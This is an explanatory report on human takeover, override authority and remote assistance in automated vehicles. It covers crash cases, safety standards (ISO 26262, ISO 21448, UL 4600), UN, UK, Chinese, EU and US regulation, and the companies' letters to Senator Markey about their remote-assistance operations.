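In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people on a test track supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After about half an hour, a vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did nothing. Twenty-one people, or 28 per cent, hit the object. They had been looking at it, and some had their hands on the wheel. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, so they would have passed a gaze check, but they had come to expect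 the car to respond.

Some drivers experience mode confusion, which means they believe the vehicle is in one mode when it is in another. For instance, a driver may think a Level 3 system is driving when only Level 2 assistance is on, and then wait for a takeover demand that won't come. Offering both systems in one car, each with its own button and green light, makes this mistake more likely.

Regulation 185 requires the car to keep presenting the information a person would need to take over. ETSC, the Netherlands and the UK proposed to clarify that the car should do this continuously, for example with ambient lighting, warning lamps or a change in dashboard colour. A chime that sounds once at the moment of the switch is easily missed, but someone who looks up from a phone later can still see that the cabin lighting has changed from blue to white.

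Germany and the UK have nevertheless proposed letting an ADS hand over to driver assistance, in a proposal dated 3 December 2025 and listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025). This would make the handover less abrupt. A car that reached a stretch with faded lane markings could keep helping with the steering while the person took responsibility for watching the road, which would support someone whose steering is unsteady for the first half-minute. However, if the person touched the wheel without understanding that they now had to watch the road, the car would go on driving much as before with nobody watching. It might then drive into an obstacle without the warning it could have been trusted to give before the handover.

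That risk would be lower if the vehicle required the person to confirm the switch and blocked it until they had paid attention to the road for several seconds. Some risk would remain, since 28 per cent of the attentive drivers in Victor and colleagues' study crashed. The UN working group has not settled the matter, and GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2028 as the deadline for intermediate drafts of the next amendments.

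### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China. The car had driver assistance, not an ADS. Its highway navigation feature steered, controlled speed and changed lanes, but the driver had to supervise it constantly.

Roadworks had closed the car's carriageway and diverted traffic to the other side. Xiaomi published a timeline based on the car's data a few days later.

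| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Warning that the driver is mildly distracted |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22° to the left and presses the brake pedal 31 per cent of the way |
| 22:44:26 | Speed 105 km/h; brake pedal at 38 per cent |
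| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Collision, at a last recorded speed of about 97 km/h |

The driver had two to four seconds from the obstacle warning to the impact. She responded within about one second, much faster than the average in Zhang and colleagues' studies, so a slow reaction can't explain the crash. At 116 km/h, a car travels about 32 m in the second before the driver brakes and then needs roughly 65 m to stop at 8 m/s², for a total of about 97 m. At the speeds in the timeline, the car covered about 60 to 120 m after the warning. Full braking might have stopped it in time if the warning came four seconds before the impact, but not if it came two seconds before.

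A Level 3 system under Regulation 157 would normally have given the driver at least ten seconds to take over, about 320 m at that speed, and would have had to stop for the barrier on its own if she had not responded. A Level 2 system does not have to give this much notice, because the driver is supposed to keep watching for hazards such as roadworks. She had already received two warnings about her attention, but a car that drives smoothly for 17 minutes encourages the expectation that Victor and colleagues found on their test track.

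The SU7 also had automatic emergency braking. According to Xiaomi, the system on this version reacted to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers but not to barriers or traffic cones, so a driver could not count on it as a last resort to avoid hitting those.

### China's rules after the crash

In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving" and to stop testing unfinished features on their customers. In September, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to update their software, because the highway driver-assistance feature might fail to recognise or warn of some unusual situations.

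The ministry also wrote a mandatory standard for driver assistance. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that keep to one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route, as the SU7's did, and includes requirements for data recording and user training. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists the Level 2 standard as GB 47955-2026.

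The Chinese government published a separate standard for Level 3 and Level 4, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, so neither mandatory standard was in force at the end of 2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, written for European companies, explains that Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's readiness to resume control. Makers must also publish their systems' limits and users' duties on dashboards and websites, not only in the owner's manual.

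If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop by itself. In February, Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) described a draft standard under which the car would move to a place where it would not hinder traffic. Under the published standard, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim for the roadside, but may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. These rules are more demanding than the 2021 version of Regulation 157, under which the car slows down in its current lane.

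### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

An automatic stop is predictable. Drivers behind see hazard lights and a car that slows steadily, and an assessor can test the manoeuvre hundreds of times. But its safety still depends on where the car stops. Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway may cause a crash, while moving to the hard shoulder requires the car to cross a lane when its sensors may be failing.

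A crash in San Francisco showed how pulling over can go wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and came to a halt with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. It dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

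Cruise had good reasons to make its cars pull over after a collision by default. San Francisco's fire department had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped in the road and blocked fire engines, and most drivers would move to the kerb after a minor bump. But a human driver who had just hit a person would have got out to look. The software misidentified the situation and applied the default, and nobody was at the wheel to stop it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and regulators later penalised the company for withholding details of the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars so that they would stay put after a crash like this one.

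The new UN rules also favour staying put. In its comment on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes a requirement for the vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance objects that this seems to assume help will arrive at once, when emergency response times vary greatly. The objection is reasonable, because the rule could leave a damaged car on a level crossing with passengers inside. But the woman in San Francisco would not have been dragged if the car had stayed where it was. A car that has just hit something may have misread the scene, so in most places moving is riskier than staying put.

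The rules are vaguer for stops without a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed guidance in April 2026 under which any ADS that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it relies on a fallback user. But the regulation doesn't define an unsafe location. SAE International also noted that makers need not report a stop just because the car ended up in an unsafe location or came into conflict with other traffic on the way (GlobalAutoRegs). A maker would have to report a serious crash like the one in San Francisco, but an authority might never hear about a hundred cars that stopped just beyond a blind bend without being hit.

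### May the person interrupt the stop?

A fallback user may wake up halfway through an automatic stop and want to drive on. Regulation 157 allows this if the person is holding the wheel and attentive, the same test that applies during a transition demand. China's Level 3 standard also says the car must not prevent the fallback user from intervening. After the stop, the driver has to restart the vehicle before switching the ADS on again, which prevents a sleepy driver from immediately reactivating it and falling asleep again at 130 km/h.

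Letting the person interrupt the stop helps if the car is about to halt on a railway line or in front of a lorry. But someone who has ignored every warning for ten seconds is unlikely to drive well, and someone woken by a shaking seat and flashing lights may grab the wheel and swerve. The attentiveness test filters out some of these people. It adds a short delay, but this matters less than in most takeovers because the car is already slowing down.

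The argument is weaker for a Level 4 car, whose occupants may be children, or adults who are drunk or unable to drive. GlobalAutoRegs mentions the right to intervene only for Level 3 in its summary of the Chinese standard. A robotaxi passenger may still need to ask the car to stop somewhere else, but that doesn't require letting the passenger steer.

### Who is responsible when the time runs out

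The UK has written the transition demand into its criminal law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is a person who sits where they could take control while an authorised system drives. The user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself, so if the car runs a red light, the authorities pursue the company behind the system. The user keeps a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

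The immunity continues during a transition demand. It ends when the person takes control or the time allowed runs out, even if the person has not touched the wheel. To be authorised, the system must give people enough time to prepare and must deal safely with those who don't respond. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

The Scottish Law Commission helped prepare the reform through a consultation that closed in March 2021. The reform covers only vehicles that can perform the whole driving task, so the driver of the Xiaomi SU7 would not have been a user-in-charge and would have been responsible for the driving throughout.

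A fixed deadline makes clear who was responsible at a given moment, provided the car has recorded when the demand began. Oddly, it also means that a user who misses the deadline loses the immunity while the ADS is still driving. If the user sleeps through a ten-second period at 70 mph, for example, the ADS then steers and brakes for almost eight seconds before the car stops, at a deceleration of 4 m/s². The FIA argues that responsibility "should not be transferred to the user" while an automated system is performing the driving task. Under that principle, the company would be responsible for those eight seconds.

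The British rule can be defended on practical grounds, because without some penalty a user-in-charge could ignore every demand and leave the car to stop on the motorway, putting other people at risk. That reasoning applies to someone who hears the warning and keeps watching a film, but much less to someone who has had a heart attack, or who took the wheel in the ninth second and had no time to see what was ahead. A prosecutor would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving, and a court could consider the circumstances, but the person would already have lost the simple protection of immunity.

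## How safety standards weigh human control against its risks

British law assumes that a user-in-charge who has been warned can drive safely, so it gives them time to take over. Engineers make similar assumptions when they decide how much protection a car needs against its own faults. If most drivers could correct a fault, the maker can do less to prevent it. The maker loses that allowance when nobody in the car can intervene.

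### Rating the same fault with and without a driver

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each hazard in a particular driving situation by how badly people could be hurt (severity), how often the car is in that situation (exposure), and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm (controllability).

| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
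|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | So unlikely that engineers can ignore it | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90 to 99% could avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1 to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could avoid it |
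| 4 | – | More than 10% of driving time | – |

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. If the total is lower or any rating is 0, the maker's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

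Suppose a fault in a lane-centring system slowly turns the wheel towards the next lane at 130 km/h. A crash at that speed could kill, so severity is 3, and motorway driving is common enough for an exposure of 4. An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel can resist a gentle turn. If at least 99 per cent of drivers would manage it, controllability is 1. The three ratings then add up to 8, and the system needs ASIL B.

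If the same fault occurs in a car whose only occupant is asleep in the back, controllability is 3, the total is 10 and the system needs ASIL D. The standard also considers whether other road users could avoid the harm, but it would be hard to argue that nine in ten of them could avoid a car drifting into them at motorway speed. A fallback user reading a newspaper makes the fault little more controllable than the sleeper does, because people usually need several seconds to take over.

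The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) affects how rare a dangerous fault has to be. For random hardware failures, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours at ASIL B and fewer than one in 100 million at ASIL D. Suppose a supervised car only just meets the ASIL B target and a driverless car only just meets the ASIL D target. The fault occurs in the supervised car once in 10 million hours, and the driver fails to correct it one time in 100, so the car crashes once in a billion hours. The driverless car has no driver to correct the fault, so it crashes once in 100 million hours, ten times as often, even though it meets the strictest level.

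This comparison leaves out ASIL D's stricter rules for software and testing, and real failure rates may be well below the targets. But ISO 26262 has no level above ASIL D, so a manufacturer that removes the driver may have to justify the remaining difference another way.

Some ratings are the same with or without a driver. Most drivers could not correct a fault that turned the wheel sharply in a fraction of a second, so the steering would need ASIL D in either car.

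Removing the driver also rules out the easiest response to a fault. A lane-centring system that detects a fault in itself can switch off and leave the steering to the driver. In a driverless car, switching off the steering would be dangerous, so a second system has to keep steering until the car has stopped. ISO 26262 allows a maker to meet ASIL D with two channels developed to ASIL B requirements, if they are independent enough that no single fault can disable both.

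### When the override is the hazard

The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2018 that a Waymo test driver had dozed off alone on a motorway in California and switched off the automation by touching the accelerator. Nobody was steering, and the car hit the central barrier. ISO 26262 is of little help in this case because it deals with malfunctions, and the automation switched off as its designers had intended.

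ISO 21448 covers such cases by requiring makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use they did not intend but could expect. It excludes tampering and deliberate attempts to cause harm. Misuse is direct if it triggers dangerous behaviour by the vehicle, as the test driver's foot did. It is indirect if it weakens someone's ability to deal with that behaviour, as when a driver watches a film while using driver assistance.

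To find such cases, analysts can go through each control and ask how a person might misuse it. The person might misread the display, misjudge the situation, press the wrong pedal or break a rule on purpose. The analysts then work out what the vehicle would do and change the design if the risk is too high. One remedy for the sleeping driver is Regulation 157's rule that a pedal press can end automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. But a safeguard can also create a hazard. If a check on the driver delays a necessary swerve by half a second, the analysts have to assess that delay too.

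Some vision-language-action (VLA) models also let people give the car instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) treats these instructions as a source of hazards that earlier automated systems did not have. Telling a car to turn left is harmless at an empty junction but dangerous when a tram is coming the other way, so the paper's method links each instruction to the driving situation at the time. Its case study is SimLingo, one of the planners that Bulat and colleagues tested.

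### What a safety case must cover about people

Carmakers used to argue that a car was safe by collecting the documents that each standard required. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that this is no longer enough for automated driving, which needs a safety case. If the safety case relies on a person, the carmaker has to show that the person can do the job.

UL 4600 covers vehicles designed to drive without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must address, but doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a design. These topics include how the actions of occupants, pedestrians, mechanics and others affect safety. For instance, if a maker relies on a technician to clean the sensors each morning, the safety case needs evidence that technicians will do it. UL 4600 does not require a manual override, but a maker that relies on one must also support that reliance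 with evidence.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design and testing of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It combines faults, performance limits, cybersecurity and the tasks that remain with the user in one safety argument. It developed from *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019), a paper by eleven companies including BMW, Intel and Baidu. The companies wanted drivers to switch automation on or off only through an explicit action that left little doubt about their intent. A long press on two buttons would show intent more clearly than a nudge of the wheel, but it would take longer in an emergency.

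Tests can settle only some of the claims in the safety case that the UN rules require. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites a clause in Regulation 157 that requires the system to aim for stable motion in its lane to avoid confusing other road users. The clause gives no measure of confusion, so the manufacturer has to argue that the system complies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has also found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

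Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want Regulation 185 to include more detail on who has final authority during a handover. In October 2026 they proposed that the ADS reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle becomes unsafe. If the user was not suitably engaged when the handover time ran out, the ADS would end the handover. It could then resume driving if the user had asked for the handover, or otherwise bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition.

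The proposed amendment also responds to a concern that manufacturers might read the current text as requiring an automated driving system (ADS) to start a handover whenever a user asks. For systems that need no fallback user, it would allow a handover only if the ADS assessed the user as available to drive. This would protect a drunk passenger who asked to drive, but it would also deny control to a sober passenger wrongly assessed as unavailable, so the safety case would need evidence about that error as well.

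### The case for a final human override

Supporters of an override point to failures that nobody foresaw. ISO 21448 asks makers to look for unknown hazardous situations, but makers cannot show that they have found them all. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo simulated what would probably have happened if the operators had not taken over, and 29 simulations ended in a collision or other contact, compared with 18 actual contacts over the same period. By this estimate, the operators prevented more contacts than occurred, although a passenger looking at a phone would not have done as well.

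Cars in a fleet also share software, so they can all miss the same hazard. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101. The state has barred the company from freeways until it shows its cars can handle such zones and emergency vehicles. An attentive person in the driver's seat might have noticed the closure even if the software did not.

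Another argument is about consent. Millar (2014), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, compared a designer who settles a life-and-death choice for the user with a doctor who makes a decision that belongs to the patient. On this view, people should keep some say over the risks a machine takes with their lives. The comparison is weaker on the road than in a hospital, because an occupant who overrides the car also endangers pedestrians, who have not consented to the risk.

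The government-appointed German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gave weight to both freedom and safety in its 20 rules of 2017. It objected to forcing people to use fully automated transport if that reduced them to a "mere network element", but held that automated driving could be ethically required if it prevented enough harm. It wanted a clear distinction between driverless systems and those in which a driver remains accountable and can overrule the machine, but it did not demand an override in every vehicle.

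Responsibility is also central to the literature on meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its surroundings. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. An engineer or fleet manager far from the car might meet the second condition, but a sleeping driver with a working steering wheel would not. This literature therefore gives more support to keeping people responsible than to keeping a steering wheel.

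At first, lawmakers gave more weight to the driver's ability to override the system. A 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic accepted automated functions that met UN vehicle rules or that the driver could override or switch off. Germany's 2017 law required highly automated cars to let the driver override them at any time. Since 2022, the Vienna Convention has also allowed an automated driving system to take the driver's place, subject to national law.

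### The case against it

In 2015, Google was developing a small car without a steering wheel or pedals, and it argued in a letter to NHTSA that such controls could reduce safety because occupants might try to override the system's decisions. The company's experience with a motorway system had influenced this view. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, told reporters in 2017 that people testing the system had napped, put on make-up and used their phones. The company stopped developing features that relied on drivers to take over.

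Attentive people can also make things worse by taking over. In *The Very Human Challenge of Safe Driving* (2018), Krafcik described a test driver who took over when another car moved into the lane. The driver steered into the next lane and hit a motorcyclist coming up from behind. Waymo's simulations indicated that the software would have avoided the collision if the driver had not taken over. Both this result and the 29 simulated contacts that count in favour of human drivers come from Waymo's analysis of its own product.

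Drivers who panic may press the wrong pedal, and many people take a taxi because they have been drinking. A passenger could also grab the wheel as a joke or during an argument. Removing the controls prevents all of this, but the vehicle must still be able to stop safely when its main system fails.

Sparrow and Howard (2017) argued in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* that manual driving will become hard to justify morally if fully automated vehicles put other people at less risk than human drivers do. Their conclusion depends on that condition, and a fleet could have fewer crashes overall and still make errors that any driver would have caught.

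On responsibility, opponents of the override can cite Elish (2019), who argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people with little real control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures. Including a steering wheel may therefore do more to protect the manufacturer's reputation than to protect the passenger.

### Comparing the expected harm

There are real cases for and against human override, so a designer needs to know how common each kind is. The only relevant cases are those in which the human and the system would act differently, since otherwise an override changes nothing.

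Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the human is right. Let *W* be the average harm from yielding to a human who is wrong, and *R* the average harm from refusing one who is right. Yielding then causes an average harm of (1 − *q*)*W* per disagreement, and refusing causes *qR*. Yielding is better when:

q > W / (W + R)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the human has to be right in more than half of the disagreements for overrides to reduce harm overall. Even a human who is rarely wrong can fall short of this. Suppose that in a million driving decisions the system is wrong 10 times and the human would be wrong 100 times, never on the same decision. The human would be right 99.99 per cent of the time overall, but in only 10 of the 110 disagreements, or 9 per cent.

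The table adds invented amounts of harm. For steering, either mistake causes 20 units of harm. For braking, an unnecessary stop causes 1 unit and a missed stop causes 20. The last row adds an alertness check that blocks 95 of the 100 mistaken inputs, but also 2 of the 10 correct ones.

| Policy | Harm from steering | Harm from braking |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 2,000 | 100 |
| Never yield | 200 | 200 |
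| Yield only if the person passes the check | 140 | 45 |

On these figures, a car should yield to the driver's braking even without a check, but yielding to steering without one does ten times as much harm as never yielding. Yielding to steering is better only if the check is very good. If it blocked only 90 of the 100 mistaken inputs, the harm would rise to 240 units, more than if the car never yielded. For braking, the check reduces the harm by only 55 units, and a short delay to every necessary stop could cancel that out. This difference may help explain why Regulation 157 considers the driver's attentiveness for steering but not for braking.

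Whether the vehicle should yield to the human depends on how often the software is wrong. If it were wrong 1,000 times in a million decisions, the human would be right in 91 per cent of disagreements, and yielding would be better for steering as well as braking. If it were wrong only once in a million, the human would be right in about 1 per cent, and yielding would be worse for both. A test operator may therefore need full authority over a prototype, even if the mature version would be safer without a steering wheel.

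Nobody has reliable values of *q* for ordinary passengers. Waymo's 29 simulated contacts show how often trained operators were right to intervene, but estimating *q* would also require counting the takeovers that made things worse. The formula also gives no weight to consent. Someone who believes that people have a right to take control could accept some extra harm to preserve that right, but they would still have to say how much of the harm other road users should bear.

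### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's general rule on human control of AI, Article 14 of its AI Act (2024), requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

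Article 14 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2 exempts AI systems covered by certain product laws from most of the Act's requirements, and Annex I lists the EU's vehicle-approval and vehicle-safety regulations among those laws. The Act instead amended both regulations. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under them for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

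That duty is weaker than a requirement to comply, and it falls on the Commission rather than on carmakers. Even if Article 14 did apply, it would not necessarily require a steering wheel, because the measures it requires depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A stop button for passengers or a remote operator who can request a stop might be enough. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles already provide for such an operator. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), if the maker's safety concept relies on a remote operator, the vehicle must give the operator views of its interior and surroundings to assess the situation.

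### American rules for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals

US law has no general rule on whether a human must be able to overrule an ADS, but some vehicle standards are written for vehicles with a driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. In a 2016 reply to Google, NHTSA said it could treat the software as the driver under some standards. It could not waive the foot-control requirement by interpretation, however, so Google would need a new rule or an exemption.

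NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year from its safety standards. General Motors' Cruise applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one (Levin, *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*). Zoox instead certified in 2022 that its vehicle already met the standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025, when it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and Zoox agreed to withdraw its claims of compliance.

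Zoox then received the first exemption for a commercial service of this kind. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers items including manual brake controls, mirrors, windscreen wipers and sun visors. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon’s Zoox wins limited federal approval for its autonomous vehicle* reports that the company's petition covered eight standards.

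The exemption's conditions go beyond equipment, requiring Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems exceeded the requirements of the waived standards, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. A vehicle with good brakes can still fail to use them at the right moment, so the exemption does not show whether passengers would be safer with a brake pedal.

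Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The two-seater has no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla certified it without an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. Holt (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* that the agency is reviewing the process and data behind that certification, and how Tesla decided that some standards did not apply to a vehicle with no human driver.

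The size of the fleet is unclear. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026) reports about 1,000 Cybercabs, but Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that Texas had registered only 45 by the morning of 4 September. NHTSA's answer to Google in 2016 and its treatment of Zoox both count against Tesla's approach, though the agency has not announced a finding.

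NHTSA may soon make the dispute less important. It has proposed ending the requirement for manual brake pedals in self-driving vehicles, and it is reviewing the standards for gear shifting and windscreen defrosting. Connected Automated Driving reports that the UN's June 2026 amendments already allow designs without driver controls. Morrison expects the first federal safety standards for ADS by the end of the Trump administration. If NHTSA drops the pedal requirement before those standards are in place, manufacturers could remove the brake pedal while no federal standard tests how well the software drives. They would not need an exemption, so they would avoid the cap and reporting conditions that Zoox accepted.

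## When a remote assistant advises or takes control

If a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals gets stuck behind a fallen tree, its passengers can't drive it out. The companies that run these vehicles employ people in distant offices to help over a mobile network. In remote assistance, they send information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. Directly controlling the steering, brakes or accelerator is called remote driving.

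Much of the public detail about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. He sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, and all seven replied by the end of March. The companies were describing their own operations to a critic, and they left some of his questions unanswered.

### From the request to the answer

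The vehicle usually starts the exchange with a remote assistant. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's driverless lorries send a request when a situation would benefit from human judgement, such as an unusual road closure. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in his reply to Markey that Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra check when the automated driving system could confidently carry on. Waymo's system passes each request to an available agent trained for that kind of problem. Between requests, the agents don't watch any particular car.

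The remote assistant then looks at the scene. Zoox's assistants can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and can see the ADS's planned next action. Motional gives its assistants access to the outside cameras and sensors but not the ones in the cabin.

Some requests need only a yes or no. In others, the agent either approves a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed or suggests a different path. When a Motional car stops at a blocked pick-up area, for example, the agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get round it. McNamara told Markey that agents answer within seconds on average. The ADS stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers.

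The ADS also decides whether to act on the remote assistant's advice. McNamara describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If nobody responds to a request from an Aurora lorry, the lorry should reach safety on its own, for instance by pulling off the motorway. A Motional car that still can't continue stays where it has stopped, and the company may send someone to it.

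In effect, the assistant proposes an action that the ADS can reject, much as a checker can reject a planner's trajectory. This works well against dangers the sensors can measure, such as a cyclist in the path. It works much less well when the vehicle sent the request because the software could not interpret the scene, since the software then has no reliable basis for checking the assistant's answer.

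### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7.55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and none of them crashed.

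The car was right to stop. Its software was unsure about the signals, and the remote agent's answer removed the car's reason for waiting. No crash followed, so the way past the bus was probably clear, and a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

A wrong "no" could have killed a child, which is far worse than holding up an empty car for perhaps a minute with a wrong "yes". A designer could therefore require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus. This would add work for the staff, but only in a fairly rare situation.

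All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) rightly argues that the incident casts doubt on this. It also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation because the agent worked in Michigan, and a slow connection seems unlikely because the answer was still wrong when the car moved off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

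Waymo's software can probably make the same mistake without human input, since the company had issued a recall over school buses a month earlier. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case in Austin on 25 March.

Remote staff can also prevent harm after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, it stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. In San Francisco in 2023, by contrast, the Cruise car pulled over by itself, dragging the woman who was underneath it. However, McNamara wrote that Waymo's ADS will pull over after detecting a collision with or without an agent's confirmation.

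### When the remote operator may drive

Tesla gives its remote operators more control than the other six companies do. Karen Steakley, a policy director there, told Markey that the operators can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. If all of that fails, they may take direct control, but only when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph and the ADS grants access. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for the emergency services or its own field staff.

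Waymo does not use remote drivers, but it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the way. It is arguable whether this counts as remote driving, since the prompt sets both the speed and the steering. McNamara wrote that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

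Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. If a signal takes 150 milliseconds (ms) to travel each way, a remote driver sees a child step into the road 150 ms late, and the brake command takes another 150 ms to reach the car. In those 300 ms the car travels 1.3 m at 10 mph and 4 m at 30 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's low speed limit keeps the extra distance short. An agent advising a stationary car can think for several seconds without adding any distance.

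Remote driving is most useful when the ADS is the problem. If a car has stopped on a level crossing and its software rejects every suggestion, more advice won't move it. But a system that lets an employee steer the car could also let an attacker do so. Aurora says its own design has the advantage of avoiding this risk, because nobody can control the steering, brakes or accelerator from outside the vehicle. An attacker who broke into Aurora's system could still send false advice, though the ADS would check it. Tesla protects its remote driving system with encryption and strict log-in rules, and checks the connection and the state of the car before accepting a command.

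### Staff, delays and missing figures

The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff. The delays are one-way. Waymo gave medians while others gave averages or typical ranges, so the comparison is rough.

| Company | Where the staff work | May they drive? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
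| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. About half are in the Philippines, but only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* describes the agents as monitoring the fleet, which contradicts McNamara's account that they wait for requests.

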